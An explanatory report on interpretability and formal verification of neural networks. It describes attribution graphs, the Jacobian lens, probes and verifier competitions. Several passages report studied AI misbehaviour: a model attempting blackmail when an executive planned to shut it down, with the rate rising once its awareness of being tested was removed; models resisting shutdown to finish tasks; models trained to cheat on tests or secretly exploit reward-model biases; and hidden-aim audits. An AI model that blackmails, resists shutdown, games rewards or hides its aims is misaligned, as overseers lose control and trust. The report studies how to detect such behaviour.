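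It is even harder to tell how a model will handle unfamiliar inputs. Researchers name a feature after the images in an existing collection that activate it, but something else may activate it in fog or at night. Colin and colleagues warn that a model with readable features may still fail when conditions change. The circuit search removes any edge that makes no difference to any of the 128 photographs, even if that edge would be decisive for another kind of image. A "pedestrian" circuit found using only photographs of people on foot could therefore omit connections that matter for recognising someone in a wheelchair. An engineer could repeat the search with photographs of wheelchair users, but would first have to realise that the original set lacked them.

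## What can current tools reveal inside the largest models?

Researchers developed many of these tools on image classifiers and later adapted them to large language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) says that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's inner computations, began with vision models. The largest language models now take in images, write code and operate software, so they can do harm in ways nobody listed in advance.

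Many of the tools for interpreting vision networks also apply to language models. Language models are transformers, like the vision networks in which Żukowska and colleagues searched for circuits. They also store overlapping features, and sparse autoencoders can separate some of these. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He believes that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. If so, the 30 million features are at most about 3 percent of the total.

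Some experiments are easier with text than with photographs. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described one to the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2025. A researcher asks a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, then which sport Babe Ruth plays, and copies the activations of one part of the network from the first run into the second. If the second answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part carries the relevant fact. Researchers looking for a zebra circuit used the same principle, but they needed software to paint the zebra out of each photograph.

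A successful experiment can support three very different claims about a model:

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a concept | "The model represents this request as harmful" | A measurement that tracks the concept on new inputs |
| Explaining a computation | "The model reached 'Austin' by way of 'Texas'" | Changing the intermediate step changes the answer as predicted |
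| Ruling out a behaviour | "The model will not deceive its users" | Good reason to believe that every route to the behaviour would be visible |

### Tracing one answer

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that led a language model to produce a particular next token. Amodei gives the example of a model that answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, or identified the state first.

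To find out, researchers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a transcoder. It takes the input to one of the network's processing blocks and predicts the block's output as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The researchers then run the prompt with these features in place of the blocks, add an error term for whatever the features miss, and freeze the attention weights at their values for this prompt. The input to each feature *t* is then an ordinary sum:

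input to t = Σ (aₛ × wₛₜ) + error terms + bias

Here *aₛ* is the activation of an earlier feature *s*, and *wₛₜ* is the strength of its connection to *t*. Their product is the weight of the arrow from *s* to *t* in the graph. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a feature that promotes "Austin" has a strength of 0.6, the arrow between them has a weight of 1.2. Software removes the weak arrows, and people group and name the features that remain.

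In the Dallas graph from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". A weaker arrow runs directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, seems to use both routes. Jack Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by replacing the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin alone would not produce that answer, so the result is good evidence for the graph's explanation of the computation.

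But Lindsey and colleagues found the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. Even a successful graph doesn't show why the model attended to one word instead of another, because the attention weights are frozen. It also covers only one prompt, and the model may compute its answer differently when the question is reworded.

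A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation it performed, so it can't replace tracing that computation. When the same team traced how Claude adds 36 and 59, they found one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. Claude's explanation, when the team asked for one, was the standard school method of carrying the one.

### Words that a model is ready to use

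The Jacobian lens, a newer method, turns the activations in a middle layer into a ranked list of words without needing a dictionary of features. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key tests on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers, *h*, for every token. A small change in those numbers passes through the remaining layers and alters the scores of the words that the model might produce, at that position or later. The Jacobian is the table of these effects. For each layer *ℓ*, the team averaged it over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

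J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

*W_U* is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores, and *norm* rescales the numbers. Averaging matters because the same activation can have different effects in different contexts. If raising it by 1 adds 3 to the score for "spider" in one context and subtracts 3 in another, the average is zero and "spider" doesn't appear on the list. The list keeps the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say. An older method, the logit lens, skips the averaging and treats middle-layer activations as if they were final. It works well in late layers but poorly in early ones.

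The list often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers produce "spider". When the team swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activations unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in Haiku 4.5.

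The lens directions might still matter less than other directions that represent the same concept. To check this, the team built a second representation of each concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. They split this representation into a part made of lens directions, which typically held 10 to 15 percent of the variation, and a remainder. They then swapped each part separately on 90 questions.

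| Part exchanged | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Lens directions | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens directions held at their original values | 6% |

A small share of the variation had most of the effect on the answer. The same could be true of the part of a model's activations that sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct.

In another test, the team replaced one concept with another, such as France with China, in questions about capitals, languages and continents, and ran similar tests with months, animals and numbers. Only 76 of the 192 swaps gave the predicted answer, or 101 when the team doubled the strength of the swaps. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had detected only weakly, especially numbers. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may store them in directions that the lens does not contain. The experiment can't distinguish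 between these explanations.

### What the lens misses

The most important negative result is that a model can use information that does not show up in the lens. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage of text and break each line at about the right column, which requires keeping track of the line's length. While it does this, no numbers appear in the readout, and swapping one number's lens direction for another's does not change where it breaks the line. If someone asks how long the line is, numbers appear, and the same swap changes the answer from 46 to 65.

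In a related experiment with a passage in Spanish, the team replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues call this kind of processing automatic, and acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will bypass the lens. A harmful habit could also bypass the lens if training had reinforced the habit often enough.

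The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. The list of tokens also doesn't show how concepts relate, and some readouts make no sense. The lens finds almost nothing in roughly the first third of the layers, and the team does not know whether this is a fact about the model or a weakness of the lens.

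The method also works on images, at least in a model whose vocabulary can describe them. In one example, the readout showed that Sonnet 4.5 had recognised a face. The method would reveal much less about an ordinary image classifier, whose vocabulary is its list of labels. A lens on the classifier that mistook snow for evidence of a bear could produce "bear" or "dog", but not "snow".

The paper compares its results with global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious in humans when many parts of the brain can use it. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, two of the theory's developers welcome the comparison but consider it incomplete, partly because the model lacks the brain's sustained feedback loops. Other contributors add that the comparison leaves open whether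 the model feels anything. These points don't affect the lens's value as a tool. Nanda's contribution is more relevant to that value, since it includes an independent replication of some of the findings on a model whose weights are public.

### From a readout to a warning

Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on a test in which Sonnet 4.5 reads a fictional company's email. The emails show that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, the readout included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The team then removed the directions for words connected with tests and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

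The modified model explicitly said the situation was a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or about 7 percent, up from 0. The absence of blackmail in the original runs therefore depended partly on the model recognising the test, which nobody could have learned from those results alone. The modified model still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds. Because the 7 percent rate comes from a modified model in an invented situation, it does not estimate how often the unmodified model would attempt blackmail in real use.

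The team also examined models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks. As it began replying to ordinary programming requests, its readout contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick", which were almost absent from a normal model's readout. Another had learned to please reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training, by exploiting their supposed biases. For example, it would add chocolate to recipes and conceal why. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readout even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23. The logit lens did not find either word in this model, and neither word appeared in the readout of a model without the hidden aim.

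These results show that a hidden aim can leave a detectable trace, but the researchers already knew what they had implanted and which words to count. In the second model, "bias" appeared in a list of mostly ordinary words, such as "assistant" and "bot". An investigator who did not know what to look for might easily have missed it.

### Searching without knowing the answer

Anthropic had already used the reward-pleasing model in a blind audit, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). One group trained the model, and four teams that did not know its objective tried to discover it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth failed; it could only chat with the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

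Amodei cites the exercise as practical evidence for interpretability because some of the successful teams used its tools productively. Nanda also counts it as a success for sparse autoencoders. The exercise is the best evidence here that the tools can help people find something they weren't told to look for. How much the tools contributed is unclear, because the successful teams could also search the training data. The exercise also involved only four teams and one model with a single planted aim.

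A failed search would be harder to interpret. Suppose that 20 percent of models had a hidden aim and that an audit detected it three times out of four, with no false alarms. After an audit that found nothing, the probability of a hidden aim would be

(0.20 × 0.25) / (0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80) ≈ 0.06

The drop from 20 percent to 6 is useful, but it does not rule anything out. It also relies on a detection rate measured on aims that developers planted. They can only plant aims they have thought of, and an aim that arose by accident might be harder to find.

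### When a simple probe wins

Often, people do know what they are looking for. For example, a company may want to detect requests for help with a crime. It can use a linear probe, which is about the simplest classifier there is:

score = w · h + b

To train a probe, an engineer collects activations *h* from harmful and harmless requests and finds the direction *w* that best separates them. According to the summary of Wiblin's interview, probes identified harmful requests with 99.9 percent accuracy, even when the wording had bypassed the model's normal refusals. In experiments by Nanda's team, probes did better than more sophisticated methods, including sparse autoencoders.

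Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They compared probes trained on autoencoder features with ordinary baselines on more than 100 datasets, including conditions where they expected the features to help, such as scarce data and wrong labels. The autoencoders gave no consistent advantage.

One reason is that training rewards an autoencoder for rebuilding activations from few features, not for separating one kind of example from another. This can produce odd features, such as Nanda's example of a feature for words starting with E that does not respond to "elephant" because elephants already have their own feature. Autoencoders also require a lot of storage and computation. Nanda's team used 20 petabytes of storage, and about as much computation as training GPT-3 took, to make a set for Google's Gemma 2 models.

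Even with 99.9 percent accuracy, most of the probe's alarms would be false if harmful requests were rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the probe is equally accurate on harmful and harmless requests. In a million requests, it would catch nearly all of the 100 harmful ones but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9 percent of its alarms would be correct. It would still be valuable as a first filter. Having a language model read every request might cost 100 times as much as the probe, but having it read only the 1,100 flagged ones would cost little.

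A probe detects only the concept its labelled examples define. It may also pick up information the model encodes but does not use, so high accuracy does not show how the model computes its output. In the hidden-aim audit, no team could have trained a probe for the aim at the start, because nobody had the labels. A sparse autoencoder is more useful there because it produces a catalogue of features that people can search.

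### How much understanding is enough?

No result so far comes close to ruling out an unwanted behaviour in a large model. In a review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the dangerous failures that behavioural tests handle badly. Researchers disagree about whether ruling out unwanted behaviours should remain the goal.

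Amodei is the most optimistic. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. His main reason is that behaviour is poor evidence about deception, just as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. In 2025, he said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose advanced models within five to ten years. He feared this might be too late, because extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

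The blackmail experiment supports his reason, since it exposed a tendency that had not appeared in 180 clean runs. But detecting most problems falls short of showing that a model has none. Amodei argues that each advance in interpretability improves the odds, even if the tools remain imperfect. A hospital scanner is worth having even though it misses some tumours, but hospitals can measure how often it misses them by following patients over time. Nobody has a comparable record for naturally occurring deception in AI.

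Nanda once hoped for a full understanding of models but now thinks it is probably out of reach. He told Wiblin that models are too complex and messy for anyone to guarantee that one is not deceptive, and that no other approach to safety will provide that guarantee either. Wiblin suggested that deception could hide in the last 10 percent of a model, or the last 1 percent, that researchers don't understand. Nanda also warns that attractive explanations often turn out to be wrong. In a well-known experiment, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and gave directions accordingly. The edit appeared to have replaced a fact, but when someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered "Rome". The edit had left the original fact in place and added a signal strong enough to drown out other facts.

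His alternative is to combine several imperfect safeguards. If three safeguards each miss 10 percent of dangerous cases and their failures are independent, together they miss only 0.1 percent. But if they all miss the same cases, the combination still misses 10 percent. A model that can tell when it is being tested could weaken several behavioural checks at once. This makes interpretability more valuable as one of the safeguards, provided its failures have different causes from those of the behavioural checks.

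The case for full reverse engineering starts from the idea that networks may use concepts people don't have. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12 when necessary. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and a probe for the human method would have missed it. Researchers understood the network's method only afterwards.

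They therefore want researchers to break a network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. They define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. An approach discussed here would let someone rule out a behaviour only if it could make such predictions. The review combines the views of 29 researchers, including Nanda, and accepts that the field still has much work to do.

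Researchers have fully reverse-engineered only small pieces of networks. The modular addition network had a single task with a known answer. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka observe that most current research addresses only fragments of the larger goal. Attribution graphs are useful for a quarter of prompts, which is far short of predicting a model's behavior on arbitrary inputs. Full reverse engineering may still be possible, but these limits are a strong reason not to make the safety of models already in use depend on it.

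Other researchers have turned to narrower goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Nanda's team in December 2025, recommends choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on proxy tasks, practical tests that stand in for those problems. The team also prefers to try the simplest method first. For example, when some models resisted being shut down before they had finished a set of maths problems, Nanda's colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan read the models' written reasoning. The models seemed to be treating the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the task. Telling them that allowing the shutdown was more important reduced the resistance to zero. That controlled change is better evidence than the written reasoning, which can misrepresent how a model reaches its answer, as the addition example shows.

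A practical method can also change a model. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write honest reflections when interrupted and asked for them. They then tested it without interruptions on cases where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22, so the improvement depended largely on those directions. On a second test, which involved hidden instructions to deceive users, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing such directions raised it only to 0.23.

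Proxy tasks may not resemble the problem that matters, which Barez and colleagues list among the field's open problems. The honesty training improved behaviour that its designers knew how to score, and a probe for harmful requests works because people can label examples. Nobody has labelled examples of a capable model pursuing an aim that its developers never imagined, so it is hard to know whether a tool that does well on proxy tasks would detect such a model.

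## What can be proved about a trained perception network?

Formal verification avoids the hardest part of interpretability, which is working out what the network's units mean. It works well on small networks and is improving quickly. But a proof needs a precisely stated property, and for perception, people can precisely state only some of the properties they care about.

### The question a verifier answers

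A verification problem consists of a network *N*, an input specification Φ, which picks out a set of inputs, and an output specification Ψ, which picks out the acceptable outputs. In the notation of Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, the question is whether

for every input x: if Φ(x) is true, then Ψ(N(x)) is true

A verifier is a program that tries to answer this question. It either returns a proof or a counterexample (an input that satisfies Φ but whose output violates Ψ), or runs out of time.

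Local robustness fits this form easily. Take a photograph *x₀* to which the network gives the label *i₀*, and choose a small number ε:

- Φ(x): every pixel value of x is within ε of the same value in x₀
- Ψ(N(x)): the score for i₀ is higher than the score for every other label

Researchers usually scale pixel values from 0 to 1, so one step of brightness is 1/255. With ε = 2/255, each value may move up or down by up to two steps, independently of the others. The margin is the score for *i₀* minus the highest other score, and the network is robust around *x₀* if the margin stays positive under all such changes.

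A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. A verifier must be sound, but many give up completeness to save time, so their failure to prove a property does not show that it is false.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

Imagine a classifier for images of just two pixels, *x₁* and *x₂*, with two labels and the margin

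f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

For the image (0.5, 0.2), the margin is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With ε = 0.1, *x₁* can range from 0.4 to 0.6 and *x₂* from 0.1 to 0.3. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the margin is at least 0.1 for all these images.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, carries a lower and an upper limit through each step:

- x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.5, 0.9]
- x₁ − x₂ lies in [0.1, 0.5]
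- neither can be negative, so the ReLUs change nothing
- f lies in [0.5 − 0.5, 0.9 − 0.1] = [0, 0.8]

Interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of 0, so the proof fails even though the property is true. Both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, so f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, and the exact range is [0.2, 0.6]. The lower limit is too low because interval arithmetic subtracts the second unit's highest value from the first unit's lowest. The first unit is lowest only when x₁ = 0.4 and the second is highest only when x₁ = 0.6, so no image can produce both values.

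Now let *x₂* range from 0.1 to 0.5. The second ReLU's input, x₁ − x₂, then lies in [−0.1, 0.5], so that unit is on for some images and off for others. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1.1] for the margin. The engineer can do better by treating the two cases separately:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit is on, so f = 2x₂, which is at least 0.2.
- If x₁ < x₂, the second unit is off, so f = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.5.

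Every image falls under one of the two cases, so its margin is at least 0.2. No higher bound holds, because the image (0.4, 0.1) has a margin of exactly 0.2.

### Bounds first, then cases

Real verifiers use the same two ideas, limits and cases, on networks with thousands or millions of units. Bound propagation passes limits through the network layer by layer. The interval version is very fast, but it does not track how the units depend on one another, so its limits tend to widen with every layer.

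Better versions keep track of each unit as a linear function of the input. A ReLU that may be on or off is not linear, but a straight line can enclose it from above. If its input *z* runs from *l* (below zero) to *u* (above zero), then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the widened example, l = −0.1 and u = 0.5. Replacing the second ReLU with this line gives f ≥ x₁/6 + 11x₂/6 − 1/12, which is at least 1/6, or about 0.17. Linear bounds therefore prove that the margin is at least 0.1 without splitting into cases, but they can't prove the true limit of 0.2.

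Branch and bound closes such gaps. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole problem. If the bound is too weak, the verifier picks a ReLU that may be on or off, splits the problem into those two cases, and computes a bound for each. It sets aside the subproblems it has proved and keeps splitting the rest until none are left or it finds a real counterexample. Proving that f is at least 0.2 would take a single split.

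*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) works through a small example in which the property turns out to be false. The network has two inputs, and its output plus 2.5 must never be negative. The verifier's first lower bound on that sum is −2.1, but the input that seems to violate the property is a false alarm. The verifier splits the problem in half, and both halves produce false alarms too. When it splits them again, it proves the property for two of the four quarters, gets another false alarm in the third, and finds an input in the fourth that actually violates the property. Zhang and colleagues reached the same answer in two fewer steps by first examining the subproblems that seemed most likely to contain a violation. On 690 larger problems, this ordering made verification up to 80 times faster.

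Speed matters because the number of cases can grow exponentially. If *k* ReLUs may each be on or off, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, so 300 such units allow up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice, one good bound can settle a huge number of combinations at once. Ren and colleagues report search trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems for the five small image classifiers they tested.

Researchers don't expect to find a method that is fast on every network. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, like a large family of other problems with no known fast general solution. The proof uses a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether each letter in a list of clauses such as "A or not-B or C" can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

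A small network can represent such a puzzle. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(B − A − C) outputs 1 if the clause "A or not-B or C" is false and 0 if it is true. The puzzle has a solution when some input makes all such units output 0. A few more units can rule out in-between values, since ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1) is zero only if A is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

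In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe 100 test problems built in this way from 3-SAT puzzles. The organisers know in advance which puzzles have solutions, so they can catch verifiers that give wrong answers. But the theorem is about worst-case networks. A trained pedestrian detector may be much easier to verify than a network built from a puzzle, or it may simply be too large to verify.

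### Guarantees by vote

Randomised smoothing works on networks of almost any size because, unlike branch and bound, it doesn't have to follow the computation through every layer. It turns the original classifier into a new one that makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the original network on all of them, and returns the most common label.

If someone changes the original image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies moves slightly too. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out the exact limit in 2019. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the winning label stays the same for every change smaller than

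R = σ × z(p)

Here *p* is the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning label, and must be more than one half. A share *p* of a bell curve lies below the point *z(p)* standard deviations above its average. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, z is 1.28 and R is 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

The formula is a theorem, but nobody knows *p* exactly. Cohen and his colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower limit that had at most a 0.1 percent chance of being too high. Each certificate therefore has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong because of sampling error, a risk that a branch-and-bound proof does not have. The certificate also applies to the vote, not to the original network, so a car that relied on it would have to run its network many times on every frame.

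In return, smoothing produces guarantees for full-sized ImageNet photographs. In 2019, Cohen and his colleagues certified the correct label for 49 percent of test images at R = 0.5. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71 percent in 2022 by using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it.

A radius of 0.5 is small for images of this size. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a photograph by one brightness step moves the image a distance of √150,528 / 255, or about 1.5, three times the certified limit. The same certificate covers a change to a single value of nearly half its full range. Radii from smoothing and values of ε from exact verifiers therefore describe differently shaped sets of images and are not directly comparable.

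### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The best evidence on exact verifiers comes from their annual competition, VNN-COMP. The organisers run every tool on computers of equal cost, and each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The organisers listed 13 tools in 2026 and presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July.

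The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The second-place verifier, vibecheck, settled 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Anthropic's AI coding tool, Claude Code.

We can learn little about perception from these totals, because many of the networks are tiny. Nearly a third of the problems involve sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters. Another 186 involve ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and 300 units. When researchers first tried the ACAS Xu problems, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, the three best tools settled all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. This shows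 how much easier such problems can be in practice than the worst case of 2³⁰⁰ suggests.

Image networks are harder to verify. On 200 problems about classifiers for CIFAR-100, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images with 100 labels, α,β-CROWN found 127 proofs and 33 counterexamples and left 40 problems unsolved. The classifiers have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, had already removed those that a basic method could prove, so solving 80 percent is a better result than it may seem. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, about a thousandth the size of a standard one. Only one group of problems uses a full-sized ImageNet classifier, VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. In some of that group's 18 problems, only a single pixel may change.

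Certified accuracy is a more useful measure of what a network can guarantee. It is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and whose labels a verifier has proved robust. The competition's organisers took six classifiers from recent research and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet has 64 × 64 pixel images with 200 labels, and CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 pixel images with 10 labels.

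| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

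These networks were trained in a way that makes them easier to verify but less accurate. Ordinary networks label well over 90 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Even the networks trained for changes of at most ε = 8/255, which people would barely notice, mislabel more than 40 percent of unaltered images.

The last column shows that the verifier sometimes limits what can be proved. Because it ran out of time on some images, the true share with a correct and robust label could be anywhere from 66 to 73 percent in the first row, and from 60 to 75 percent for the wide network in the second. The wide network may well be the more robust of the two, but nobody can tell until verifiers get faster. A limit of 1,000 seconds is also far too long for a car to check each frame as it arrives.

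A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed verifier, NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, and one from the winner. They may have missed others, because for most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance. A false claim of proof earns full points if no other tool finds a counterexample. The organisers include some problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples to catch such mistakes. In the longer term, they want every verifier to write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it.

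### Proving where things are

Many perception networks output positions instead of labels. A position is rarely exactly right, so a useful specification has to define how much error is acceptable. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, verified a network that finds 23 points on a parked airplane, such as places on its wings and tail. Other software uses the points to calculate the airplane's position and orientation relative to the camera. The network has about 657,000 parameters and takes 64 × 64 pixel images.

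For Φ, Luo and Liu started from a real photograph *x₀* and made altered versions *x₁*, *x₂* and so on, with people or vehicles pasted in. The specification covers every blend of these images:

x = w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

For Ψ, they began with the largest acceptable error in the airplane's position and orientation, then calculated how far the 23 points could move before causing an error that large. An earlier method limited each point separately, while the new one limits all the points together, so a larger error in one is acceptable if the others make up for it.

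The verifier first computes limits on the network's output for every blend. It then searches within those limits for an output that puts the points too far from their true positions. If it proves there is none, the network is robust for that photograph. If it finds one, the result is only "unknown", because the limits are loose and the network might never produce that output.

The table gives the results for photographs with one object pasted into the background. The percentages cover only photographs on which the network was accurate enough before any change. The test column shows how many of these photographs passed a check of 100 random blends.

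| Error allowed in angle and in position (three directions) | Passed random tests | Proved | Proved by the earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°; 4, 4 and 20 m | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% |
| 5°; 2, 2 and 10 m | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| 2°; 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | 100% | 71.6% | 0% |
| 1°; 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% |

A specification that fits the task can make a big difference. With the second set of limits, the earlier method proved nothing and the new one proved almost everything, for the same network and photographs. With the strictest limits, the true figure is between 10 and 89 percent, which is too wide a range to be much use. Proving results is harder still when objects cover part of the airplane. With four such objects, the new method proved only 52 percent of cases even under the loosest limits, although every case passed the random tests.

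The set of inputs is also narrow. Blending a photograph of an empty apron with a copy that has a mechanic pasted in produces images of the mechanic at different levels of transparency, but none of the mechanic standing a metre to the left. Luo and Liu also used an approximation to convert errors in the airplane's position into errors in the 23 points, so the strict proof covers the points but not the position.

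Still, this is a stronger kind of result than robustness of a label, because Ψ refers to where the points really are. The error in locating a point on a wing can be measured as a distance from its true position in the photograph, but there is no comparable measure for a label such as "pedestrian".

### Consistent and wrong

To prove that an animal classifier is correct, someone would first have to define mathematically which pictures show a dog. Bollig (2026) remarks in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone who could do this would probably not need the network.

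Local robustness avoids the difficulty because its specification doesn't refer to dogs. The label *i₀* is whatever label the network assigned to the original photograph. If a detector labels a wheelchair user "other", a verifier may be able to prove correctly that the label stays "other" under every change of up to two steps of brightness, but the car would still not brake.

Certified accuracy rules out this failure by counting only images that the network labels correctly. But a person chose the correct label by looking at the image, and the guarantee covers only that image's immediate neighbours. Even a small camera movement can produce an image outside that neighbourhood. MetaRoom, a group of competition problems about a camera moving while it views objects in a room, covers movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

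Only a useless classifier could be robust around every possible image, because a series of small changes can turn any image into any other. With ε = 2/255, it takes at most 128 steps to turn a photograph of a pedestrian into one of an empty road. If no step may change the label, both photographs must have the same label, and so must every other image.

A sensible requirement would therefore demand robustness only for images that clearly show something, and would let the label change somewhere between them. But to write that requirement, someone would have to define which images clearly show a pedestrian. We lack that definition, which also makes a classifier's weights hard to interpret.

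Unlike a network that takes in pixels, ACAS Xu has inputs that engineers can use to define requirements. Its five inputs are quantities such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two aircraft's speeds. Verifiers have determined whether each of the ten properties that researchers wrote for it holds.

### Better languages for requirements

Part of the problem used to be the specification language. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) explain in *The CAISAR Platform* that the first version of VNN-LIB, the standard format in the competition, was designed mainly for local robustness. Users could set limits on each input and output of one network and compare its outputs, but they could not express a property that involved two networks. Specifications for large networks were also so long that people could hardly read them.

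CAISAR, their own platform, has a much richer language. In one example, a few lines specify that the first outputs of two networks must never differ by more than 0.125, for any five inputs between 0 and 1. CAISAR turns such a statement into a form that existing verifiers can handle, partly by building the extra calculation into the network. Engineers who compress a detector to fit on a car's computer could use a property like this to show that the small version still agrees with the original.

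Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, released in 2026, allows several networks and nonlinear arithmetic in one specification. Every group of problems in that year's main track was available in the new format.

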